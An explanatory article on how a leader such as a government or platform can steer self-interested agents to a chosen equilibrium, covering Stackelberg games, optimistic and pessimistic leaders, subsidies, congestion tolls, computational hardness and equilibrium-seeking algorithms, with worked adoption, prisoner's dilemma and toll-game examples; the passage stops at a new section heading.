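# Steering Self-Interested Agents to a Chosen Equilibrium: Leaders, Incentives and Their Costs

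## What does it mean to steer a population to an equilibrium?

Steering a population to an equilibrium means bringing a group of self-interested agents to a chosen stable pattern of behaviour and keeping them there. The agents may be commuters, firms, households or trading programs. Each does what serves it best given what the others do, and such a group can often settle into any of several stable patterns, some much better than others. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists study how a government, a platform or a single well-informed participant can influence where the group settles. Zino, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control*, call this the equilibrium selection problem. One of their main cases is social change, where a public authority wants people to take up a sustainable habit but peer pressure holds them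 to the old one.

The vocabulary comes from game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as any situation in which an agent can do well only by anticipating how other agents will respond. The agents are the players, and a payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one of them. A strategy is a player's full plan for responding to anything the others might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. The definition covers only changes that one player makes alone, so a group may be able to leave a bad equilibrium by changing strategies together.

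### The adoption game

Suppose people are deciding whether to switch to a new payment system that is useful only if others use it too. Not adopting gives a payoff of 0, and adopting gives a payoff of 2x − 1.5, where x is the share of the others who adopt. This formula holds, for example, if people meet in pairs and an adopter gains 0.5 on meeting another adopter and loses 1.5 on meeting anyone else. The adopter's average payoff is then 0.5x − 1.5(1 − x), or 2x − 1.5.

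In a group of 101 people, each has 100 others to look at. If everyone adopts, each person gets 0.5, and anyone who dropped out would get 0. If no one adopts, each person gets 0, and a lone adopter would get −1.5. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, but everyone prefers the first.

Adopting breaks even when 2x − 1.5 = 0, so the tipping threshold is reached when 75% of the others have adopted. A newcomer loses 0.02 if 74 of the other 100 people have adopted and gains 0.02 if 76 have. One person would therefore lose by leaving the bad equilibrium, and so would each member of a group of ten or fifty who left together. In a group of 77, each member would see 76 adopters among the other 100 and gain slightly, and the remaining 24 people would then gain by following.

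The threshold is so high because a lone adopter loses much more than an adopter gains at full adoption. It equals the lone adopter's loss divided by the sum of that loss and the gain at full adoption, or 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 75%. If the lone adopter's loss were 0.75, the threshold would drop to 60%.

People in this game care how many others adopt, not which ones, so it is an aggregative game, in which each agent's payoff depends on its own choice and on the total or average of everyone's choices. Road traffic, which *Distributed control and game design* (2019) lists among the classic examples, is aggregative because a driver's delay depends on the route taken and on how many cars are on it. The toll game, in which a leader charges for a shared resource that costs more as average use rises, is also aggregative. Aggregative games can have many equilibria. *Distributed coordination for seeking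 the optimal Nash equilibrium of aggregative games* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that in a congestion game their number can grow exponentially with the number of users and routes. The paper adds that the standard procedures by which players find an equilibrium cannot be expected to find the best one, so somebody has to intervene.

### Leaders and followers

The leader is the party that tries to bring the population to a chosen outcome, called the target. The followers are the self-interested agents who respond to the leader and to one another. Unlike the followers, the leader commits to its action or rule before the others act. They can observe this choice, and the leader cannot change it afterwards. The model goes back to 1934, when the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (English translation 2010), described a market in which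 one firm sets its output first and its rival responds. Games with this order of moves are now called Stackelberg games.

Commitment matters in the adoption game too, because people have no reason to switch if they suspect that the promised subsidy will end a week later. Even if everyone believes the leader, the followers may have more than one equilibrium. An optimistic leader assumes they will reach the one that is best for it, while a pessimistic leader plans for the worst one.

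### Choosing an equilibrium and creating one

Steering can mean two different tasks. In the adoption game, "everyone adopts" is already an equilibrium, and the leader only has to get people there. Suppose the leader pays each adopter 1.6. Adopting then yields 2x + 0.1, which is more than the 0 from not adopting, whatever the others do, so everyone adopts. The leader can then stop paying, because an adopter earns 0.5 without the subsidy when everyone else adopts and has no reason to switch back. The leader could even stop as soon as adoption had safely passed 75%.

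The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case where this fails. The police hold two suspects in a robbery. If neither confesses, each serves two years for a lesser crime, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia scores these outcomes 4 for going free, 3 for two years, 2 for five and 0 for ten. Confessing is better when the other suspect refuses (4 against 3) and also when the other confesses (2 against 0), so both confess and get 2 each. Mutual refusal would give them 3 each, but it is not an equilibrium because either suspect could do better by confessing.

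Suppose the leader is a gang boss who wants silence, and treat the scores as money, though strictly they only rank the outcomes. If the boss pays 2.5 to any suspect who refuses, refusing becomes the better choice whether the other suspect refuses (5.5 against 4) or confesses (2.5 against 2). But the boss must pay again the next time the police pick up two gang members, because confessing is the better choice without the payment. A penalty of 2.5 for confessing would work equally well and cost the boss less, since members who keep silent never incur it, but it too must stay in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of armies that used the threat of execution to deter desertion.

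Zino and colleagues proved a general version of this contrast for large populations in which people imitate whoever is doing better. If the target is not stable without incentives, no incentive that fades to zero can guarantee that the population converges to it from every mixed starting point. This is because some force pulls people away when they are close to such a target, and the population drifts off once the incentive becomes weaker than that force.

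Their result also covers a case that the two examples miss. In a very large population, 75% adoption is itself an equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching at that share. But this equilibrium is unstable. A few extra adopters lead everyone to adopt, and a few dropouts lead everyone to stop, so temporary help cannot hold the population there. Temporary help is enough when the target is a stable equilibrium.

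A planner who mistakes a dilemma for a coordination problem will end the subsidy, and people will return to their old behaviour. The opposite mistake wastes money, because the planner will keep paying the subsidy for behaviour that people would continue without it.

### How followers arrive at an equilibrium

An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent is playing a best response to the others. This definition doesn't cover how agents reach an equilibrium, which a leader needs to know to steer them to one.

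The followers may know the game, know that the others know it, and reason about what to do before anyone moves. Such followers can end up in the bad equilibrium of the adoption game because of their beliefs, since a person adopts only if she expects more than 75% of the others to adopt. Reasoning alone may not settle what she should expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a simpler game in which two players get 10 each if they match on one option, 1 each if they match on the other, and nothing if they fail to match. Both matches are Nash equilibria, and the concept by itself gives no reason to choose between them, even though it seems obvious that sensible players would go for the 10. The case for the good outcome is weaker in the adoption game, because anyone who wrongly trusts the others to adopt loses 1.5.

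Followers may instead adjust by repetition, trying things and changing course according to what works, without needing to understand the game. In the imitation model that Zino and colleagues use, the replicator equation, the share of adopters x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(2x − 1.5). The share falls at a rate of 0.125 when adoption is 50% and rises at a rate of 0.027 when it is 90%. Where such a population ends up depends on where it starts, so the leader has to move it across the 75% threshold, regardless of what anyone believes. In *On a Closed-Loop Controller for the Coevolutionary Model of Actions and Opinions* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2026), each person instead switches from time to time to the best response to what the others are currently doing and thinking.

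Much of the recent work on learning algorithms assumes less than either rule. It supposes only that the followers are no-regret learners. An agent's regret after T rounds is the total it would have earned from its best single choice, held throughout, minus the total it did earn:

Regret(T) = max over a of Σ u(a, t) − Σ u(aₜ, t)

Here u(a, t) is the payoff the agent would have got from choice a in round t, given what the others did, and aₜ is the choice it made. Suppose that in 100 rounds of the adoption game, all the other agents adopted in 90 and none adopted in the remaining 10. Always adopting would have earned 90 × 0.5 − 10 × 1.5 = 30, and never adopting would have earned 0. An agent that earned 24 has a regret of 6, or 0.06 per round. An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. With many standard algorithms, total regret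 grows no faster than the square root of T, so playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret to a tenth.

The assumption is mild, but it guarantees less than it may seem to. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, point out that such guarantees typically concern averages, while the learners' choices may keep changing from round to round. These learners also take what the others do as given and ignore their own effect on it. Learning without regret also doesn't reliably lead to a good equilibrium. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, plot learners in a small coordination game from four starting points, and from three of them the learners converge to the worst equilibrium.

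### The leader's instruments and what they cost

A leader can attach prices or payments to the followers' choices. In one scheme from *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the leader reimburses followers for what they spend and pays a little extra to those who keep to the plan, so that no other equilibrium remains. A leader that is also a player can choose its moves so that followers who learn from experience drift toward the target, without changing the game's payoffs. A leader can also directly control what a committed minority does and let the rest respond, though Raineri and colleagues object that this is often infeasible or unethical. Finally, it can offer advice and information, from private recommendations to a public advertising campaign for the better equilibrium.

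Advice costs little, but how well it works depends heavily on which job the leader has. In the adoption game, a message that everyone will switch on 1 January can work, because switching is the best choice for anyone who believes the message. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect who fully believes that the other will keep silent still does better by confessing.

The steering cost is whatever the leader pays or gives up to bring the followers to the target and keep them there. If this cost didn't matter, there would be little to study, because, as Zhang, Farina and colleagues observe, a leader with unlimited money can get any outcome, equilibrium or not, by paying people to produce it. They therefore ask whether the average payment per round can shrink to zero. Raineri and colleagues, whose leader broadcasts messages, measure cost as the number of people targeted, added up over time, so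 reaching 20 people for 30 days costs 600 person-days. For a leader that steers by its own play, the cost is the payoff it gives up by not making the moves that would serve it best right now. Because these costs are in different units, a city choosing between a subsidy and an information campaign would first have to decide what a person-day of attention is worth.

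## When the leader moves first, which equilibrium do the followers play?

Let y be the leader's decision, such as a price or a subsidy, and let z be the followers' choices taken together. Each y leaves the followers with a game to play among themselves, and that game has a set of equilibria, E(y). If J(y, z) is the leader's cost, the leader's problem is:

minimise J(y, z) over y, subject to z ∈ E(y)

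A leader that wants to maximise a payoff solves the same problem with the sign reversed.

This works well when the followers have only one equilibrium for each y. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, goes through von Stackelberg's case of two firms selling the same good. Suppose each unit earns 12 minus the firms' total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm commits first, it can make 6 units, knowing that its rival's best response is to make 3. The first firm then earns 18 and its rival earns 9.

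The formula fails when E(y) contains several equilibria, because y alone no longer determines the leader's cost. This can happen even with a single follower. In an example from Salas, the leader picks any number y and has cost |y| + z, while the follower picks z between 0 and 1 to minimise −yz. The follower chooses 0 if y is negative and 1 if y is positive. At y = 0 it is indifferent, so the leader's cost could be anything from 0 to 1.

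The optimistic and pessimistic leaders fill this gap in opposite ways:

- Optimistic: minimise over y the lowest J(y, z) among z ∈ E(y)
- Pessimistic: minimise over y the highest J(y, z) among z ∈ E(y)

In Salas's example, the optimistic leader picks 0 and expects no loss. The pessimistic leader would expect a loss of 1 at 0, so it prefers −0.1, where the loss is certain to be 0.1. Since −0.01 is better still, and so on toward 0, the pessimistic leader has no exact best decision.

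### The price of certainty in the adoption game

Suppose the leader of the 101-person adoption game pays the same subsidy s to everyone who adopts. Adopting then yields 2x − 1.5 + s. Full adoption remains an equilibrium at any subsidy. Zero adoption also remains an equilibrium unless s exceeds 1.5, because only then would a lone adopter gain by adopting.

| Subsidy per adopter | Equilibria | Leader's bill if everyone adopts |
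|---|---|---|
| 0 | everyone adopts, or no one does | 0 |
| 1 | everyone adopts, or no one does | 101 |
| 1.5 | everyone adopts, or no one does | 151.50 |
| 1.51 | everyone adopts | 152.51 |

The optimistic leader offers nothing and expects full adoption. The pessimistic leader must offer more than 1.5 per head. Again it has no best offer, because 1.5 itself fails and any higher offer could be lowered slightly and still work. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) proves that this can happen in general, with the pessimistic leader able to get as close as it likes to some value without reaching it.

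The gap of about 1.5 per head is the most that uncertainty about selection can cost this leader. It is also the most that the leader should pay for some other reliable way to get everyone to adopt together. Certainty isn't always worth the price. If each adopter is worth 2 to the leader, a subsidy of 1.51 leaves it 0.49 per head, but if each is worth only 1, the pessimistic leader does better to offer nothing and accept that no one may adopt. (A leader that can pay different people different amounts can get the same guarantee for less.)

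A subsidy of 1 might work in practice, because it lowers the tipping threshold from 75% to 25%, which is enough if a third of the population has already adopted. It looks like a waste to the pessimistic leader because it doesn't rule out any equilibrium, and the leader considers every equilibrium, however far it is from where the population starts.

### Why several followers are harder to predict than one

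A single follower with several best responses is indifferent between them, so the leader can often break the tie in its own favour by slightly changing its decision. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) cites a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir showing that, in almost all games with one follower, finitely many actions and a leader that can randomise, the pessimistic leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic leader's payoff.

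But the leader has to deviate slightly from the optimistic solution. Bulinski and colleagues prove that if the payoffs are random draws from a continuous distribution, the optimistic leader has a unique best commitment with probability one. If that commitment involves randomising, the follower always has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. This matters for security patrols, which are meant to be unpredictable. A leader that stays very close to the optimum is also vulnerable to small mistakes by the follower.

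A slight change doesn't help in the adoption game. When no one adopts, each follower strictly prefers not to adopt, and an extra payment of 0.01 would still leave a lone adopter losing 1.49.

Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, give a second reason to treat several followers differently from one. A single follower who is indifferent between two responses loses nothing by choosing the one the leader prefers. But several followers may all prefer one equilibrium to another, and then the leader has no reason to expect them to play the one they like less for its benefit.

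In an example from Li and colleagues, a leader and two followers each choose 0 or 1, and the leader loses the total that the followers earn. The followers earn nothing unless they match. If the leader chooses 0, they get 2 each for matching on 0 and 3 each for matching on 1. If the leader chooses 1, they get 1 each for matching on 0 and 100 each for matching on 1. The optimistic leader chooses 1, hoping to lose only 2, but the followers match on 1 and it loses 200. The pessimistic leader, which they call robust, chooses 0 and loses at most 6.

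The example is a strong argument against optimism because the leader and followers want opposite things. That argument doesn't apply to the adoption game, where they want the same thing. The remaining reason for caution there is that the followers doubt one another. If the leader has good evidence about which equilibrium the followers will choose, Li and colleagues suggest using that prediction instead of the worst case.

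### Near-equilibria and near-misses

Real followers may stop adjusting once they have little left to gain. An ε-equilibrium is a set of choices from which no follower can gain more than ε by changing only its own choice. Li and colleagues give an example in which a leader can't ignore the difference between an ε-equilibrium and an exact one, even when ε is tiny.

Two followers choose effort levels a₁ and a₂, with no upper limit, and each earns a₁a₂ / ((1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)). If one makes any effort, the other always gains by doing a little more, so the only exact equilibrium is for both to do nothing. But if both choose 99, each earns about 0.98 and could gain less than 0.01 by changing. The leader's payoff is −y² + 4y − 2yw, where w is what each follower earns. A leader that assumes the followers will play the exact equilibrium expects w to be 0, so it chooses y = 2 and expects to earn 4. If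 the followers both choose 99 instead, it earns about 0.08. If the followers might play any near-equilibrium, the most the leader can guarantee itself is about 1, by choosing y = 1.

Li and colleagues therefore have the robust leader plan for the worst ε-equilibrium and then let ε shrink to zero. This approach also covers games that have no exact equilibrium.

The leader may also make small errors. Coniglio and colleagues construct a game in which the leader chooses the probability p of playing one of its two actions. For one value of the game's parameter, the followers always have an equilibrium that gives the leader 1 + 99p. At exactly p = 0.5, they also have one that gives the leader 200. The optimistic leader picks p = 0.5, but it gets only about 50 if it misses that value slightly or if the followers choose the first equilibrium. The pessimistic leader picks p = 1 and gets 100.

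When the game runs over time, the robust leader may also want to change its plan partway through. Li and colleagues show this with a problem in which a leader and an opponent start at 0 and can each move up a line at any speed from 0 to 1. Say they have six hours. The leader wants to finish close to the opponent, the opponent wants to finish far from the leader, and the leader must fix its plan first. Its best plan is to move at half speed and finish at 3, so that the opponent is never more than 3 away. Suppose the opponent stands still. After four hours the leader is at 2, and the opponent can reach 2 at most. The leader would now do better to stop than to continue to 3, so it will keep to its original plan only if it has no way to change it.

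### Ruling out equilibria that mutants can invade

Some equilibria are too fragile to last, so a leader might reasonably ignore them. *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2026) excludes them with a test from biology. A population's strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants playing any other strategy would earn less than the residents. This happens if the mutants do worse than residents against residents, or if they do equally well against residents but worse against mutants. In an evolutionarily stable Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses its best strategy assuming that the followers' response passes this test. If several responses pass, the leader can again be optimistic or pessimistic about which one it will face.

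Ganzfried's example has two types of follower, A and B. When two Bs meet, each gets 1. In any other meeting, both followers get 0. The leader gets 1 if the population is all A and 0 if it is all B. "All A" is a Nash equilibrium because a single follower who switches to B still gets 0. But if a few followers are Bs, they sometimes meet each other and get more on average than the As, so B spreads. An optimistic leader, which assumes the followers will play the equilibrium it prefers, expects 1, while one that applies the stability test expects 0.

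The adoption game has the same structure when people meet in pairs and the subsidy is exactly 1.5. A lone adopter breaks even, and two adopters who meet do better. Zero adoption therefore fails the stability test, so a pessimistic leader who accepts the test can offer exactly 1.5 instead of slightly more, which saves almost nothing. At any lower subsidy, a lone adopter loses money, so zero adoption passes the test. The test does remove the unstable equilibrium at 75% adoption, but the leader's main worry is zero adoption.

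Ganzfried also applies the idea to a model of cancer treatment, in which a physician chooses doses of two drugs and the tumour cells evolve resistance. The ordinary solution gave a quality-of-life score of 0.598 and took about 2 seconds to compute, while the evolutionarily stable one gave 0.603 and took 135 seconds. Adding a requirement can't raise the best achievable score, so the difference presumably comes from numerical error. The ordinary solution also passed the stability test, so the test made no real difference to the treatment in this case. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

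### Inducing one equilibrium with a vanishing incentive

The leaders described so far need to know all the equilibria that the followers might play. Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico (2026), in *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization*, consider a leader that doesn't know the followers' game and learns by trying decisions. It sees only the equilibrium that the followers choose, which may change from one trial to the next.

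They show the problem with two followers, who choose numbers z₁ and z₂ after the leader has chosen y. Leaving out a small constant, and taking y to be positive:

- Follower 1 minimises ½yz₁² + z₁z₂
- Follower 2 minimises ½z₂² + yz₁z₂
- The leader minimises y² + y(z₁ + z₂)

Each follower's marginal cost is zero when z₂ = −yz₁, so every point on this line is an equilibrium. At y = 2, for example, the followers could play (1, −2), where the leader's cost is 2, or (3, −6), where it is −2.

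Suppose the leader repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction lowers its cost, treating z₁ as given. The leader moves toward y = 0.25 if the followers settle on z₁ = −1, and toward y = 0.375 if they settle on z₁ = −3. If they keep switching, the leader keeps changing direction. Cianchi and colleagues prove that the leader's decision can converge only if z₁ also converges.

Their remedy is a selection function φ(z), which scores the followers' choices so that exactly one equilibrium has the lowest score for each y. Benenati, Ananduta and Grammatico (2022), in *Optimal selection and tracking of generalized Nash equilibria in monotone games*, had already used such a function to choose among equilibria in games without a leader. An induced Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best decision when the followers always play the equilibrium with the lowest φ. In the example, φ = (z₁ −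 1)² + 100z₂² selects z₁ = 1/(1 + 100y²). The leader must account for this dependence on y. When it ignored the dependence in the simulation, its decision converged to the wrong value.

To get the followers to play the selected equilibrium, the leader adds βφ(z) to each follower's cost, where β is a positive number. Mathematicians call this Tikhonov regularisation. Under the conditions below, the followers' game has exactly one equilibrium for any positive β, and as β shrinks to zero, that equilibrium approaches the one with the lowest φ. The leader doesn't have to wait for this before improving its own decision. In each round, it does the following:

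1. It announces y and the current incentive βφ, and records its cost once the followers have settled.
2. It repeats this with a slightly different y, changed in a random direction.
3. It uses the difference in cost to estimate which way to move y, and takes a small step.
4. It reduces β.

The leader must reduce β quickly enough because the incentive slightly distorts the followers' responses, and dividing by the small change in y magnifies this distortion. In the theorem, the change in y in round k is proportional to k^(−1/4), and β must shrink faster than k^(−1/2). Under these conditions, the average squared slope of the leader's cost after K rounds is at most a constant times log K / √K. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 cuts this bound to a fifth. A slope near zero means that small changes no longer help, but the leader may have missed a better decision further away.

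The theorem assumes that costs are smooth, that each follower's cost is convex in its own choice, and that φ is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount). The most restrictive condition is that the followers' game is monotone. In a monotone game, when the followers move from one set of choices to another, the sum of each follower's change in choice times the change in its marginal cost is never negative. Any average of two equilibria is then also an equilibrium.

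The adoption game is not monotone, since everyone adopting and no one adopting are both equilibria but each person adopting with probability 50% is not. A temporary subsidy can move people from one equilibrium to the other, but it has to start large because a tiny incentive would not be enough.

The two-follower example shows why selection matters, but it isn't monotone either, except at y = 1, and the incentive can select the wrong equilibrium in it. At y = 0.1, φ is lowest at z₁ = 0.5. But if we solve the followers' game with the incentive added and then let β shrink to zero, we get z₁ = 1/11, or about 0.09.

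Cianchi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated energy community, which does meet the conditions on the followers' game. The community has 13 members, one at each node of a standard test network. For each of 24 hours, they decide how much power to generate, store, buy from the main grid and trade with one another. The manager sets the hourly trading prices to minimise the members' total cost while staying close to a reference price. The selection function favours high local generation and low use of the grid. The manager's cost fell and then levelled off when β decreased in proportion to 1/k. The simulation shows that the method can converge, but not how much the community gains from it, because they didn't compare the results with those of a manager who leaves selection to chance.

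Many other algorithms avoid the problem by assuming that the followers have a unique equilibrium, as *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) does.

### How hard it is to compute the best commitment

With one follower and a finite list of actions, a computer can solve both the optimistic and the pessimistic problem quickly. With several followers, the pessimistic problem becomes much harder. Coniglio and colleagues study the case where followers don't randomise. An optimistic leader can go through every combination of the followers' actions, find the best commitment that makes each combination an equilibrium, and pick the best result. A pessimistic leader must also check which other equilibria each commitment allows. In one family of games, r possible equilibria can occur in 2^r − 1 different combinations, which is more than a million for r = 20.

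The pessimistic problem is NP-hard with two followers, so no fast method solves every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With three followers, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP. *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti, 2017) shows that the optimistic problem becomes just as hard to approximate if the followers can randomise.

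In *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?*, Aussel, Salas and Schmidt (2026) found a similar divide when all costs and constraints are linear. They rewrite the optimistic problem with many followers as a problem with one follower. The pessimistic problem with many followers is equivalent to one with three levels of decision-makers, which puts it in a class that computer scientists believe is strictly harder. With a single follower, the optimistic and pessimistic problems are equally hard.

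These are worst-case results, and some games are much easier. The adoption game can be solved with one line of algebra. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) identifies two classes of games, built from interactions between pairs of players, in which a computer can solve both problems quickly if the number of followers is fixed.

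## How do prices move the total behaviour of many followers?

In the toll game, the followers have exactly one equilibrium at each price, so the leader doesn't have to worry about which equilibrium they will play.

### Solving the toll game

A large population shares a resource, such as a road. Follower i chooses how much to use it, xᵢ, at a cost of

½xᵢ² + (σ + τ − b)xᵢ

Here σ is average use, τ is the toll per unit of use, and b is what a unit is worth to the user before any costs. The term σxᵢ represents congestion, which raises the cost of each unit when others use the road more. The term ½xᵢ² makes each further unit less worthwhile than the one before. A negative total is a net benefit. Let b be 3.

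In a large population, one person has almost no effect on the average, so each user treats σ as fixed. Using slightly more changes the user's cost at the rate xᵢ + σ + τ − 3. The best choice is where this rate is zero, so xᵢ = 3 − τ − σ. Everyone solves the same equation and chooses the same amount, which must therefore equal the average. Replacing xᵢ with σ gives σ = 3 − τ − σ, or

σ = (3 − τ)/2

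Without a toll, average use is 1.5. The solution is unique because people use the road less when they expect it to be busy. In the adoption game, by contrast, people who expect high adoption help to bring it about.

The toll only moves money from the users to the leader, so we can leave it out when finding the best outcome for the whole population. If everyone uses x, each person's cost is ½x² + x² − 3x, or 1.5x² − 3x. The derivative is 3x − 3, so the cost is lowest at x = 1. Setting (3 − τ)/2 equal to 1 gives a toll of 1.

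That toll equals the harm a unit of use does to others. If one of N people uses one more unit, the average rises by 1/N. Each of the other N − 1 people is then worse off by x/N, so the total harm to them is x(1 − 1/N). In a large population this is almost exactly x, and x is 1 at the optimum. Without the toll, users ignore this harm because other people bear it.

In a small population, each user accounts for their own effect on the average, which adds xᵢ/N to their marginal cost. The equilibrium condition becomes (2 + 1/N)x = 3 − τ. A toll of 1 − 1/N now brings each user's use to 1, and this toll again equals the harm the user does to others. It is 0.99 with 100 users, 0.5 with two and zero with one.

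| Toll (large population) | Average use | Net benefit per user | Revenue per user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 1.125 | 1.41 |

The toll of 1 gives the highest total, but it more than halves what users keep. If the leader shares the revenue equally, each user ends up with 1.5, more than with no toll. In a large population this refund doesn't weaken the incentive, because almost none of what a user pays comes back to them. The toll must also stay in force, since use of 1 is not an equilibrium without it.

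### Tolls that follow behaviour

A charge equal to the harm done to others is called a Pigouvian toll, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who described the idea in 1920. To set it in advance, the leader has to know what users want. If b were really 6, the best level of use would be 2, and a toll of 1 would leave use at 2.5.

The leader can avoid this problem by setting the toll equal to current average use, σ. Each user then chooses xᵢ = b − 2σ, so average use settles at b/3. This is the optimum for any b, and the leader doesn't need to know b to set the toll. The rule also works when b differs between users. If half have b = 2.5 and half have b = 3.5, average use settles at 1. The first group chooses 0.5 and the second 1.5, which is the best way to divide that average between them.

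Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, proved a general version for large populations that choose from a finite list of actions. Let xⱼ be the share of people who choose action j, and Fⱼ(x) the part of their payoff that depends on what everyone is doing. The price of action i is

Pᵢ(x) = −Σⱼ xⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ

This is the total harm that one more person choosing i would do to everyone else at the moment. Under these prices, the population converges to the best outcome from any starting point if four conditions hold:

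- The leader knows F, such as how traffic affects delay on each road. It need not know people's private preferences, but these must simply add to F and depend only on a person's own choice.
- The leader can observe how many people choose each action and can charge for it. It need not know who they are.
- The total of the common payoffs, Σⱼ xⱼFⱼ(x), is concave (it never curves upwards), so it has no separate peaks.
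- On average, people move toward actions that pay more, and they don't all stop while someone could still gain by switching.

The proof works because, under these prices, a person who switches gains exactly what the population gains from the switch. Total welfare therefore rises whenever people move toward options that are better for them, and concavity means that they can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Sandholm shows that the concavity condition holds for road networks in which delay rises with traffic at a constant or increasing rate. The prices also help in a model where commuters choose when to leave. Early and late drivers don't delay each other equally, and without tolls there is no general guarantee that traffic settles down.

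Concavity fails in the adoption game, where the total payoff is x(2x − 1.5). One more adopter helps the existing ones by 2x in total, so Sandholm's formula gives a subsidy of 2x per adopter. Adopting then yields 4x − 1.5, which lowers the tipping threshold from 75% to 37.5% but leaves zero adoption as a stable equilibrium. When people's choices reinforce one another, a subsidy that tracks current behaviour is smallest when few people have adopted, which is when the leader needs it most. A fixed subsidy of 2, the formula's value at full adoption, would remove the zero-adoption equilibrium.

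The leader could instead ask people about their preferences and tell each of them what to do. With suitable payments, people have no reason to lie, and this approach doesn't need concavity. But the leader must then collect millions of reports and check that people comply. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002) gives the example of a driver who is assigned a roundabout route but takes the short one. The same paper shows that the leader can use a variable toll to find the best traffic pattern, then fix the toll at its current level. Traffic returns to that pattern after a disturbance, though the fixed toll would become outdated if people's preferences changed.

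### Finding the best price for other goals

Some leaders, such as a private road company, want to maximise revenue rather than total welfare. In the toll game, revenue per user is τ(3 − τ)/2, which is highest at a toll of τ = 1.5. With thousands of different followers and many prices, there is usually no such formula, so the leader needs an algorithm to set prices.

Fabiani, Tajeddini and colleagues (2020), in *Local Stackelberg equilibrium seeking in generalized aggregative games*, replace the followers' equilibrium with a list of conditions. In the toll game, suppose that use can't be negative. Then for each follower, one of two things must be true:

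- The follower uses the road, and its marginal cost xᵢ + σ + τ − bᵢ is zero.
- The follower doesn't use the road, and its marginal cost is zero or more.

Neither use nor marginal cost can be negative, and their product must be zero, which is called a complementarity constraint. With one such constraint for each limit on the followers' choices, the leader can treat the game as a single optimisation problem and solve for the toll and everyone's use together.

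These either-or conditions split the set of possible solutions into pieces that meet at sharp corners, where standard methods fail. Fabiani and colleagues therefore relax the problem by letting each product be as large as a small number θ. They solve a simpler convex problem that approximates the relaxed one near the current guess, move part of the way toward its solution, and repeat. A larger θ lowers the leader's computed cost but moves the followers' choices further from a true equilibrium. If the followers have several equilibria, the method solves the optimistic leader's problem.

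Grontas, Belgioioso and colleagues (2023), in *BIG Hype*, point out that relaxation methods often become numerically unstable as θ approaches zero. Their own algorithm leaves the equilibrium to the followers. For the road company, it would work as follows:

1. The leader announces a toll, say 1.
2. The followers adjust their use in small steps until it has almost settled, here at 1. Meanwhile they compute the sensitivity of the equilibrium, which is how much use would change if the toll rose. Here it is −0.5.
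3. The leader works out the slope of its revenue. A higher toll brings in more from existing use (1) but loses revenue from reduced use (0.5 × 1), so the slope is 0.5.
4. The leader moves the toll in the direction of the slope and starts again. If it moves by half the slope each time, the toll goes from 1 to 1.25, 1.375 and 1.4375, and approaches 1.5.

The leader needs to know only the followers' current use and how sensitive it is to prices, not their cost functions. The followers can stop short of the exact equilibrium in each round, as long as the errors shrink quickly enough. Grontas and colleagues ran the algorithm on very large simulated electricity markets, where an exact method that tests combinations of either-or conditions would be too slow.

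BIG Hype requires the followers to have exactly one equilibrium at every price. An example from Grammatico (2016), in *Dynamic Control of Agents playing Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints*, shows what goes wrong otherwise. Two followers choose numbers between −1 and 1, and each has a cost of ½xᵢ² − σxᵢ. Each wants to match the average, σ, so any number in that range is an equilibrium if both choose it. Suppose the leader adds a toll and the followers treat the average as given. With a toll of 0.01, the only equilibrium is for both to choose −1, and with a subsidy of 0.01, it is for both to choose 1. Behaviour jumps as the price passes through zero, so the leader has no slope to follow there.

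Even with a unique equilibrium, these methods may find only a local solution, one that the leader can't improve by small changes. Suppose one road user in ten has b = 7.5 and the rest have b = 2.5, so the average is still 3. Revenue per user first peaks at 1.125 with a toll of 1.5. It then falls to 1 at a toll of 2, where the light users stop using the road, and rises again to 1.28 at a toll of 3.75, which only the heavy users pay. A company that starts with a toll of 1 and makes small changes that increase revenue will stop at 1.5 and miss the more profitable toll. It could try several starting points, but that wouldn't guarantee finding the best toll.

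A single toll also controls only the total traffic. In this example, the company can't set the light and heavy users' shares separately.

### Balancing electric taxis between charging stations

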